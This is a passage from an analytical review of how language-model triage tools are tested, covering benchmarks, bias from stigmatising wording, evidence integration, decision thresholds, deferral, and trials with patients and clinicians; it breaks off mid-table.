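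A separate safety score can also mislead if its pass criterion is poorly chosen. *IyàwóBench* (2026) tested six models on patients with fever in Nigerian primary care, including 100 emergencies such as meningitis and severe malaria. A model passed if it did not recommend treating the patient on the spot, and all six scored 100%. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026) then separately counted the emergencies that a model referred to hospital the same day instead of immediately. Llama 3.1 8B had done this in 77 of the 100 emergencies.

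A delay of several hours can be fatal for a patient with bacterial meningitis. In the revised test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to recommend too much urgency, while Llama 3.3 70B erred about equally toward too much and too little.

A large gain in average performance usually brings fewer missed emergencies. Between Llama 3.1 8B and the leading models, the miss rate in Cortico's test falls from 49% to about 2%. But the nine highest-scoring models all have miss rates between 1.9% and 3.4%, with overlapping ranges. If a new model halved Astra's rate from 2.2% to 1.1%, reliably detecting the improvement would take roughly 2,100 serious cases per model, more than three times the 640 in the test.

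## How irrelevant details and new evidence change the answer

A model's score on a fixed set of cases shows how often it is right, but not whether its answers depend on the right details. Researchers can test this by editing the cases. The answer should stay the same when they add a dismissive remark about the patient (invariance) and change when they add an alarming blood test result (responsiveness).

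### A label in a patient's record

UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on the records of real emergency patients from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital behind the o1 experiment. Researchers at the Dallas medical centre paired patients who had seemed about equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse, and asked three open-source models which should come first. Given only neutral clinical information, all three models picked the patient who later got worse much more often than chance would predict. The researchers then added a single detail to that patient's record and asked again.

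Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of added detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department was harmful with every model and at both hospitals. In as many as 9.4% of comparisons, this label made a model that had ranked the right patient first put the other one ahead. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect. Results varied widely between models, and Philip Jarrett, the study's first author, concludes that each tool needs its own test against real patients' outcomes.

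Any added sentence might change a few close decisions, so comparing two wordings of a similar detail is more informative. The stigmatising wording worsened results more than the neutral one in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

However, the two wordings did not always mean the same thing. One pair contrasted "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Someone who injected heroin today is at higher risk of serious infections, including the spinal abscesses that emergency departments often miss. This detail is relevant evidence, so a model should give the patient higher priority. If it gives the patient lower priority instead, teaching it to ignore the detail would correct that error, but the model would still not account for the added risk.

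Using real outcomes avoids the need for a panel of doctors to agree on the right answer, but one patient's outcome is a noisy guide to what the model should have done. Suppose frequent visitors got worse less often than other patients who looked equally sick. Lowering their priority slightly would then be right on average, but it would still count as harmful here, because the researchers attached the frequent-visitor label to a patient they already knew had got worse.

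### Dismissive wording

*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on invented notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. The models had to choose a treatment rather than an urgency level. Clinicians wrote a neutral note for each condition, and the researchers replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences with wording that doubted, blamed or disparaged the patient. Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same. Each model answered 1,920 questions per condition, from 15 versions of the note, each with 128 combinations of name, age and other personal details.

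Each question had four possible answers. The least intensive scored 0, the two in between scored 50, and the most intensive scored 100. For the patient with a sickle cell pain crisis, a non-opioid painkiller scored 0, a moderate dose of either of two opioids scored 50, and a larger opioid dose scored 100. All nine models chose less intensive care when given the stigmatising notes. A single stigmatising sentence changed their decisions, and more sentences had a larger effect. Physicians show a similar bias, according to earlier studies that Huang and colleagues cite.

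Some of the rewording changed only the tone. A patient who "still has 10/10 pain" in the neutral note "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" in the stigmatising one. Other changes removed information. In one neutral note, the patient has 8 to 10 pain crises a year and typically needs opioids for them, while in the stigmatising version he is "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently". The second version contains less evidence that the drugs are treating a genuine crisis, which may explain part of the shift. Less intensive care is also not always worse. For knee pain, the top score went to an MRI scan and a referral to a surgeon, which many patients with sore knees don't need.

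Huang and colleagues ran the main test with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Increasing reasoning only partly reduced the bias, and having each model first rewrite the note in neutral language was less effective. The researchers suggest that the models struggle to identify stigmatising language even though it influences them.

### A triage conversation in stages

A triage nurse learns about a patient gradually, so a good test of how models respond to new evidence should reveal it gradually too. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn 425 real emergency records into conversations between a nurse and a patient. Six models then assigned an Emergency Severity Index level at five points in each conversation. The first was after four turns, once the patient had explained the main complaint.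 The others were after a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the remaining conversation, which included further history and vital signs.

The table shows how closely four of the models agreed with the recorded level, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, as in the German study of 16 models. The first column shows their agreement when they read the structured record instead of a conversation.

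| Model | Full record | First four turns | Whole conversation | Whole conversation, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

None of the four models got significantly better between the first four turns and the end, and both Qwen models got significantly worse. Extended reasoning did not help the four models. In the experiment with *ER-Reason*, it also made no difference to how well GPT-5.2 weighed each new piece of evidence.

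The models do seem to have picked up the later information. They could reconstruct something close to the main complaint from the later turns alone, and they found more danger signs in urgent cases than in mild ones. Srirag and colleagues also measured how much probability the four open models gave to the correct level, using surprisal:

surprisal = −ln p(correct level)

Average surprisal rose by between 0.74 and 1.82 over the conversation, which means that the typical probability the models gave to the correct level fell by about half at the low end and by more than 80% at the high end. The new evidence either moved the models towards wrong levels or raised the probability they gave to wrong levels they already favoured.

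The evidence for anchoring, a tendency to stick with the first piece of information, is weak in the strongest models, although the study's title gives anchoring as the cause. If the opening complaint fixed the answer, deleting it should make a large difference. By the end of the conversation, deleting it lowered kappa by only about 0.02 for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which could be due to chance. Kappa fell significantly for three of the four open models, by at most 0.09. Shuffling the turns made no significant difference to any model once it had seen the whole conversation, so the models were probably not simply following whatever came first.

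Giving the opening information some weight is also reasonable, because a nurse can often answer the first two questions of the Emergency Severity Index from the complaint and the first vital signs. But this doesn't justify the models' errors, since all of them under-triaged level 1 patients at every stage.

Three emergency clinicians read 50 of the conversations and could wait for more information before deciding. They tended to wait longer than the models, most of which decided after a quarter or half of the remaining conversation. The clinicians' kappas were between 0.89 and 0.94, and the best model's was 0.30. The clinicians' scores are surprisingly high, given that nurses at Kaiser chose the wrong level for about a third of patients, but the scores do show that the conversations contained enough information to recover the recorded level.

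Part of the gap may come from how the conversations were made. Claude and GPT-5.5 agreed on an average of 3.8 danger signs in the later turns of level 1 conversations and 1.8 in level 5 ones, so even the mildest patients sounded somewhat alarming. In a separate set of 50 conversations written by clinicians, the averages were 5.0 and 0.8. The models did better on this set, with final kappas between 0.48 and 0.63. The later turns still brought no significant improvement, but 50 conversations are too few to rule one out. For Claude Opus 4.6, the change could have been anything from a fall of 0.06 to a gain of 0.24.

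### Facts that overrule a habit

Reasoning models look better on a different test of responsiveness. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) used 100 multiple-choice questions designed to trigger a habitual but wrong answer. In one, a patient on blood thinners is less alert than usual, and the habitual response is to order a CT scan to look for bleeding in the brain. But the patient also has anencephaly, a condition in which most of the brain never forms. By the question's logic, a patient without a brain cannot have a brain bleed, so the correct answer is to gather more information.

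Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%, compared with an average of 66% for five physicians. Three other reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, did not differ significantly from the physicians, and reasoning models generally did better than versions without reasoning. Because there were only five physicians, their average could plausibly range from 55% to 75%. The study therefore supports the claim that the best models matched physicians, but not that they beat them.

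The researchers also examined the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 was consistently right on 11 of them and consistently wrong on five. Shidara and colleagues see this as evidence that strong models can avoid traps that people fall into. The comparison favours the models because choosing questions that these physicians missed guarantees a low human score. Still, the 11 correct answers show that the model doesn't just make the same mistakes as the physicians.

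Even the best model gave unstable answers on the other four questions, a fifth of this hard set. The researchers ran each question 15 times and changed the patient's age by up to ten days between runs, which should make no difference. Under their statistical rule, a question was unstable if the model got it right in between five and ten of the 15 runs.

These results need not contradict the failures in the staged conversations. In the anencephaly question, one fact logically determines the answer, and a model that reasons step by step has a good chance of finding the contradiction. Such facts are rare in real triage. A heart rate of 102 and an inhaler that has only partly worked each make an emergency somewhat more likely, and it is hard to decide how much each should count. The two studies used different models, but the ones that struggled with the conversations were mostly newer, so progress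 between versions can't explain the difference.

### Changing the cost of a mistake

The right answer sometimes depends on more than the patient. For example, a crowded hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably set different thresholds for sending someone to the emergency room. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adjust their advice when told how bad each kind of mistake is, in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*.

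The researchers used the cases from the ChatGPT Health test and asked about each one in separate conversations:

1. They asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning any decision.
2. They asked for a yes-or-no decision about going to the emergency room.
3. They asked for the decision again, after stating that a missed emergency was, for example, ten times as costly as an unnecessary visit.
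4. They calculated which cost ratio best explained each set of decisions, given the model's own probabilities.

If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit to the emergency department, the threshold for sending a patient there is about a 9% chance of an emergency. A model that sends only patients whose chance it estimates at above 50% acts as if the two mistakes were equally bad.

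Given one emergency and one non-emergency, the models in the main comparison assigned the emergency a higher probability 95 to 99% of the time. ChatGPT Health had caught only 48% of emergencies while sending about 10% of the other patients to hospital. Yamin and colleagues therefore attribute much of its under-triage to a high, unstated threshold for sending people to hospital, and less to an inability to recognise emergencies. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

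This plausibly explains part of the failure, but not all of it, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate. The ranking figures also rest on the same two emergency scenarios as the disputed 52%. They fell to between 88 and 94% on a wider set that added textbook emergencies and cases the physicians found borderline.

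Reasoning did help models adjust their thresholds when told how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed their thresholds without reasoning, but with it they followed the stated ratios closely across most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted theirs in the right direction but by too little, especially when one mistake was said to be 100 times as bad as the other.

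Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, so applying a 9% threshold to a model's own estimates may not produce the intended trade-off. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital use a sample of its own reviewed cases to choose the threshold. This can work with poorly calibrated estimates as long as the model ranks patients correctly.

### One patient through both tests

The asthma patient from the ChatGPT Health test can illustrate why fixing one kind of failure may worsen the other. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a model reads the symptoms and puts the probability of an emergency at 4%. Suppose also that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the patient should go to the emergency room if the probability is above 9%.

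Evidence changes a probability through the odds, p/(1 − p):

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a finding is among patients who need emergency care than among those who don't. Suppose the test results, including the raised carbon dioxide, have a ratio of 6. The odds that the patient needs emergency care then rise from 1/24 to 1/4, a probability of 20%. A dismissive remark such as "insists he can't breathe" should have a ratio of 1, which leaves the probability at 20%. But if the model has learned to treat such remarks as a sign of exaggeration, with a ratio of 0.3, the probability falls to 7% and the advice changes to waiting.

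A developer who notices this might train the model to give steadier answers. The middle column below shows the result if that training weakens the effect of everything the model reads, replacing each ratio with its cube root.

| What the model has read | Original model | Steadier model | Ideal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms only | 4%, wait | 4%, wait | 4%, wait |
| Symptoms and test results | 20%, go | 7%, wait | 20%, go |
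| Symptoms, test results and dismissive remark | 7%, wait | 5%, wait | 20%, go |

The steadier model's advice no longer changes in response to either the remark or the test results, so the model passes the invariance test but fails the responsiveness test. Restoring the full effect of evidence would fix that failure, but the remark would also influence the advice again.

Lowering the threshold is another option. If a miss counts as 20 times as bad as an unnecessary hospital visit, the patient should go to hospital when the risk is above 4.8%, and the original model gives the right advice with or without the remark. But the remark still lowers the model's estimate, so it could change the advice for a patient closer to the new threshold. The lower threshold also sends more people to hospital unnecessarily.

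The ideal model ignores the remark and gives the test results their full weight. Whoever builds it has to decide which details are irrelevant, and that can depend on the patient. The UT Southwestern study included "17 visits in the past 12 months" among its stigmatising phrases. That detail should make no difference for someone with a sprained ankle, but frequent emergency visits for asthma are a recognised risk factor for a fatal attack, so it could be a reason to treat a patient with asthma more urgently.

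A fair test would therefore make both relevant and irrelevant changes to the same patients' cases. One score is the share of relevant changes that produce the correct new answer, minus the share of irrelevant changes that alter the answer. A program that sends everyone to the emergency room would score zero, as would the steadier model on this patient. The original model would also score zero, because it correctly changes its answer in response to the test results but also changes it in response to the remark. Its mistake is easier to find, because deleting the remark changes the advice.

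## Systems built to give the same triage answer every time

Developers may be able to make triage more dependable without a more capable model. Nurses on telephone health lines follow written guidelines, which list the questions to consider for each complaint and the advice that goes with each answer. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, describe a system that makes a language model, GPT-5.2, follow the guidelines too. It covers adults only and works like this:

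1. The model reads the nurse's note of the call and extracts the patient's age, sex and main reason for calling.
2. Search software ranks the 314 guidelines by how closely their titles match the note and keeps up to 50.
3. The model picks one of these. If two fit, it should prefer the one for the more specific part of the body, and a life-threatening condition takes precedence.
4. The model answers every question in that guideline with true or false. Anything the note doesn't mention counts as false.
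5. Ordinary code goes through the answers from the most urgent level down and stops at the first "true". That question's level becomes the recommendation.

Some questions direct the program to a more suitable guideline, and it then repeats the last two steps with that guideline. The model never picks the urgency level itself, and a nurse can see which question determined it.

One test scenario describes a 59-year-old woman whose left arm suddenly went weak half an hour ago, making her drop a pan. Her strength returned within five minutes. The reference answer is to go to the emergency department now. The guidelines are proprietary, but presumably one question covers weakness that is still present and calls for an ambulance, and another covers weakness that has gone away. Answering no to the first and yes to the second is easier than weighing up the whole case. But if 30 answers all have to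 be right and errors are independent, the model needs 99.8% accuracy on each question to triage 95% of patients correctly.

### One model used in four ways

Janiszewski and colleagues compared this system with three simpler ways of using GPT-5.2. The raw model saw only the note and a list of urgency levels with definitions. A second version had to search the web for triage guidelines before answering. In the third, the model received the full text of the guideline that the system would have selected, and chose a level after reading it as a whole. These are the results on 566 invented scenarios:

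| Method | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline executed step by step | 95% | 4% | 2% |
| Guideline read as a whole | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| Web search | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| Raw model | 47% | 10% | 44% |

Most of the gain came from having the right guideline. Executing it step by step added about five percentage points (roughly 28 scenarios), too large a difference to be due to chance.

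The raw model's 47% understates how well it did, because the scenarios use 14 levels, some very close together, such as seeing a doctor within 24 hours and calling one within 24 hours. When the researchers merged the same answers into five broad bands, the raw model got 61% right and under-triaged only 4%, compared with 3% for the full system. About half of that 3% were cases in which the system answered no question "true" and gave no recommendation. A service could pass these cases to a nurse. The full system's main benefit was therefore fewer unnecessary escalations, with over-triage falling from 35% to 2%.

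### Ten runs of the same scenarios

To measure repeatability, the researchers ran each method ten times on 50 of the scenarios, using the five bands. They plotted the results as grids with one column per scenario and a red cell for each run that missed the correct band. An entirely red column means the method got that scenario wrong in all ten runs. In the table, consistency is the share of the ten runs that gave a scenario's most common answer, averaged across scenarios.

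| Method | Average accuracy | Consistency | Answer changed | Right in all ten runs | Wrong in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline executed step by step | 96.6% | 0.974 | 3 of 50 | 47 | 0 |
| Guideline read as a whole | 91.8% | 0.970 | 6 of 50 | 43 | 1 |
| Raw model | 65.8% | 0.946 | 10 of 50 | 28 | 12 |
| Web search | 70.6% | 0.922 | 13 of 50 | 28 | 9 |

The consistency scores of the two guideline methods differ by only 0.004, or about two answers in 500, yet one method was right every time on four more scenarios. That gap could be chance, but the larger test found a difference in the same direction. The raw model shows more clearly that a system can be consistent without being correct. Its consistency score was 0.946, but it got almost a quarter of the scenarios wrong in every run.

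The raw model got 28 scenarios right every time, 12 wrong every time, and ten right only some of the time. Its answer changed only in those ten, so it gave the same wrong band every time in each of the 12 it always got wrong.

Web search made the model slightly more accurate on average but less repeatable. The searches can return different pages each time, which may explain why the answer changed in 26% of scenarios.

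### Majority voting

A cheaper way to steady a model is to ask it several times and take the most common answer. If only two answers are possible and each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least three of five attempts are right is

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

If a single answer has an 80% chance of being correct, voting raises that chance to 94%. If the chance is 40%, voting lowers it to 32%, because the wrong answer is more likely to win. If the chance is zero, it stays at zero after voting.

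The ten-run results suggest that voting would hardly have helped the raw model. About 70% of its errors came from the 12 scenarios it always got wrong. On the ten scenarios with mixed results, it was right in about 49 of 100 runs, so voting would probably have fixed some and made about as many worse. Even if voting had fixed all ten, accuracy would have risen only to 76%, far below the full system's single-run average of 96.6%.

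A majority vote across repeated runs would not easily have removed the guideline system's remaining errors either. All of them fell in three scenarios, on which it was right in 13 of 30 runs, so its answers there were close to coin tosses. Disagreement between runs would be more useful as a warning. A service that ran the system twice and sent every disagreement to a nurse would catch many of these errors, but this check would catch none of the errors that the raw model repeated on every run.

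### Past cases and stepwise prompts

Other researchers have also improved triage by changing the system around the model. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, used real triage notes from a Hong Kong hospital. For each patient, their system retrieved relevant passages from the local triage guideline and similar cases from 3,000 earlier visits. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, used both to choose one of five triage levels. Senior nurses who hadn't seen the original triage decision set the reference answers.

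On 236 patients, accuracy was 80.2% with this material and 54.2% without it. When the researchers grouped the five levels into three, adding the material reduced over-triage from 68 patients to 30, while under-triage barely changed, from four to three. As with the telephone guidelines, the system mainly made the model overestimate urgency less often.

The study reports a 95% interval of 79.5 to 80.8% for accuracy, which seems to cover only the variation between repeated runs. With 236 patients, the uncertainty about accuracy on other patients is about five percentage points either way, which is still small compared with the 26-point gain.

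In a pilot with 200 patients, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed about equally well, and performance depended mainly on whether they had the retrieved material. This fits Benning and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step prompting seems to matter more than model size. These results show that better instructions can improve performance more than switching between models of similar ability. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, so capability may still matter.

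This evidence is also somewhat circular. Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a system built around certain guidelines on scenarios written for the same guidelines. Each scenario tests one guideline question, so a model without the guidelines can lose marks for advice that another doctor would accept. The Hong Kong study has a better check because it also tracked most patients' outcomes. Of 130 who turned out to be seriously ill, its system had recognised 124 as high-risk, while the nurses who first saw them had recognised 117.

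### Notes that leave things out

The telephone system did much worse on cases from other sources. It got 58% right on 37 vignettes from a 2015 test of symptom checkers, and in most of its errors it chose the wrong level. Without any guidelines, the 12 models in *AcuityBench* averaged 60% on the clear cases from the same source. The two tests used different scales, but the guidelines gave the system no visible advantage. On 43 vignettes from another study, the system got 41% right, and in more than half of its errors it gave no recommendation.

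Clinical experts told Janiszewski and colleagues that these vignettes lacked the detail the guidelines require. A nurse would have asked another question, but the program treats anything not mentioned as absent. If someone writes that they have been wheezing all day and their inhaler isn't helping, the program will answer "false" to any question about being too breathless to speak. It will give that answer every time, so getting the same result in ten runs would not reveal the problem. The researchers are developing a version that can answer "unknown" and then ask the caller or hand over to a nurse.

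The test repeated only 50 scenarios, which is a small sample even for judging how the system handles similar ones. The system didn't get any of them wrong on every run, but by the rule of three, it could still always get up to about 6% of similar scenarios wrong. In a single run, it was 98% accurate on these scenarios, compared with 94.4% for the five expert nurses who checked them, a difference of only one or two scenarios.

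### Deciding only the clear cases

A system can also become more dependable by deciding fewer cases. This is easier with a decision model, which gives a probability for each of a fixed set of answers, such as the levels of a triage scale, instead of writing a reply. In *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, Bontrup (2026) tested 16 such models on 233 synthetic cases and 10,000 real ones.

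The models were mediocre as complete triage systems. The best results were 72.1% correct on the synthetic cases and 56.1% agreement with an existing triage algorithm on the real ones. The models were better at recognising emergencies early, from little more than the main complaints, risk factors and answers about danger signs. Given one emergency and one non-emergency, the best model gave the emergency the higher probability 87% of the time. At a 5% error margin, it could classify about half of users as emergencies or non-emergencies, and the rest would go on to a full symptom assessment.

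Suppose that 1,000 people use the service, that 100 of them have an emergency, and that a 5% margin lets the model wrongly clear 5% of the emergencies and wrongly flag 5% of everyone else. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a model with 87% discrimination can decide about 53% of cases under this rule, which fits the reported half. The same assumptions give approximate results for other margins:

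| Error margin | Users decided | Users deferred | Emergencies wrongly cleared | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 720 | 280 | 10 | 90 |
| 5% | 530 | 470 | 5 | 45 |
| 2% | 340 | 660 | 2 | 18 |
| 1% | 240 | 760 | 1 | 9 |

Cutting the margin from 10% to 1% prevents nine missed emergencies and 81 false alarms, but the model then decides only a third as many cases. At the 5% margin, it clears about 436 people, five of whom (1.1%) have an emergency. That is within the 1 to 2% that the American College of Emergency Physicians accepts for chest pain. Yet 50 of the model's roughly 530 decisions (9%) are wrong, because the 5% is calculated separately for everyone with an emergency and everyone without one, including people whose cases the model defers.

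The deferred group would include about 47 emergencies, which the full assessment would need to identify. If it missed one in ten, that would add nearly five missed emergencies to the five missed by the model.

How often a system should defer depends on the cost of deferring, C(deferral), as well as the costs of a miss and a false alarm compared earlier. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of models that read brain scans, traces this idea to Chow's "reject option", which formalised the trade-off between errors and abstentions. If the full assessment is always right, the system should defer whenever C(deferral) is lower than both p × C(miss) and (1 − p) × C(false alarm), where p is the probability of an emergency.

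If a miss carries a penalty of 10, a false alarm 1 and a deferral to a nurse 0.2, the system should clear patients whose probability of needing hospital care is below 2%, send those above 80% to hospital and defer the rest. If nurses are scarce and the penalty for a deferral is 0.5, the limits move to 5% and 50%, so the system defers less often.

In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) pooled four studies of AI triage in adult emergency departments and found a discrimination score of 0.874, almost the same as Bontrup's. They warn that this score does not establish that AI triage is better at the thresholds that matter clinically.

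### When deferral fails

An error margin chosen on one set of patients may not hold for the next. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial decision model, on public cases from *CARE-Bench*, where the right action is sometimes to ask for more information. Thresholds that kept unnecessary requests for information to 10% on one part of the data gave a rate of 15 or 16% on new cases, depending on how the question was put to Jev. Chance could explain some of the excess, since there were only 98 relevant cases, but *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) warns that good calibration on one dataset cannot certify a system's risk in use.

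Jev was poor at recognising when it lacked information. When it could either ask for more information or choose one of three levels of care, it asked at only three of the 37 points where it should have. You and colleagues then asked it separately whether the information was sufficient. Jev correctly answered no at 36 of the 37 points, but it also answered no at more than half of the 98 points where the information was sufficient. A service that used this question would rarely advise too early, but it would keep questioning many people who had already told it enough.

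Combining different models would not have solved this either. The researchers gave four general-purpose language models the same choice of four actions, and the models recognised between none and ten of the 37 points. Given these counts, at least three of the five models could have agreed to ask for more at five points at most. Models from different companies can miss the same points, so a majority vote can miss them too.

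Decision models can also repeat the same mistakes. *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026) tested two of them on extracting the tumour stage from 200 cancer reports. Reversing or shuffling the possible answers changed accuracy by at most two percentage points, and one model's wrong answers did not depend on the order. Copying facts from a report leaves less room for judgment than triage does.

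Jev itself was highly repeatable. At most two of 135 decisions changed when You and colleagues repeated the separate question about missing information word for word, but 15 to 17 changed when they reworded it. A hospital could get almost the same answers every time by always using the same wording, but it would still have to test those answers against reviewed cases to find out whether it had chosen the right wording.

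## What happens when patients and clinicians use the models

In most tests so far, the model received a case that someone had already written up. A real patient has to choose what to type and then decide what to do about the reply, and a busy doctor may not read the reply at all.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial of patients' use of the models. The models did much better alone than when people used them.

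### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. They chose from five levels of care: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain each case. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema.

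The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK to play the patient in one or two scenarios. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web before answering) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to each model 60 times.

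| Who decided | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of the three | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that it named one in somewhat under half of cases. The four groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. Across all groups, people chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

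In an online summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues write that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. This is true for naming the condition, but for the triage decision the trial supports only the weaker claim that these models didn't help. With 600 responses per group, it could have missed a difference of a few percentage points in either direction.

### Where the information went missing

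In conversations with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. Participants named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. More than half of the drop from 95% therefore came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

The earlier part of the loss occurred partly because people left out information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. Several people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's reply could be. One person seems to have withheld information on purpose to test the model's suggestions against it.

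The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model gave part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Because the messages were not identical, this could be a failure of either invariance or repeatability.

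Lin concludes in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that chatbots must get much better at asking for information that patients don't know is relevant. The *CARE-Bench* results suggest that newer models still often give advice too early. But asking better questions would address only the earlier part of the loss.

The later part of the problem was how people used the answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad. The Boston study accepted a correct diagnosis anywhere in a list of five. That is a reasonable way to measure help for a doctor, but the Oxford participants would have got much less from such a list.

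Free-text answers in *AcuityBench* often put the reasons to go to the emergency department after milder advice. This is more worrying given the Oxford results, which suggest that many people wouldn't give those reasons enough weight.

Poor communication explains fewer of the errors in choosing a course of action. The models alone were wrong in 44% of cases, so even a participant who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would often have made the wrong choice. A better model could reduce those errors even if people used it the same way.

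### Simulated patients and newer models

Testing with real people is slow, so researchers often use a second language model to play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this with the same scenarios. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, a much higher rate than the real participants. Their choices also varied too little, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario they were either right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten.

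The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. In scenarios where simulated patients scored ten percentage points higher on the course of action, real participants scored only two or three points higher. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores had no relationship. The models' scores on exam questions were no better at predicting how people would do. Models scored above 80% on questions about some conditions that fewer than 20% of participants identified with the models' help.

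Testing ChatGPT Health with scripted patient replies, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose, would therefore answer only part of OpenAI's objection. It would show whether the service asks useful questions, but not whether worried people give useful answers or act on the advice.

The trial ran between August and October 2024. All three models are long out of date, and none was a reasoning model. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether people using them would also do better. Reasoning could plausibly improve the model's choice of care, and perhaps its questions, but it can't supply a symptom the patient never mentions.

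The participants also weren't ill. Someone with a terrible headache doesn't have to remember it from a page of text, and may describe it better than a volunteer paid £2.25. But fear might make that person read the answer less carefully. We can't tell from the trial which effect is larger.

### Doctors with a language model

Early trials found little benefit from giving doctors a model, although doctors should be better than patients at judging its suggestions. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a trial in late 2023 that randomly assigned doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine to work with or without GPT-4. Mehandru and colleagues cite two randomised trials in which doctors with GPT-4 did no better at diagnostic reasoning than those with conventional resources.

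Training may help. Hoodline's *Boston's New AI Hotshot Out-Triages ER Docs, Study Finds* (2026) mentions a randomised trial in Pakistan in which doctors trained to use a language model scored substantially higher than doctors with standard resources. These trials all measured answers to written cases. A Mount Sinai physician cited in KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) said after the Boston study that the open question was how to introduce such a model in a way that improves care.

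### AI Consult in Kenya

The best evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. When an officer finishes a section of the notes, such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o reads the record and returns one of three colours. Green means no concerns and yellow means optional advice. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer still makes every decision.

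*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians checked the notes for errors. The last two columns below are estimates calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error prevented | Rate without the tool | Rate with it |
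|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% | 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% | 48% |

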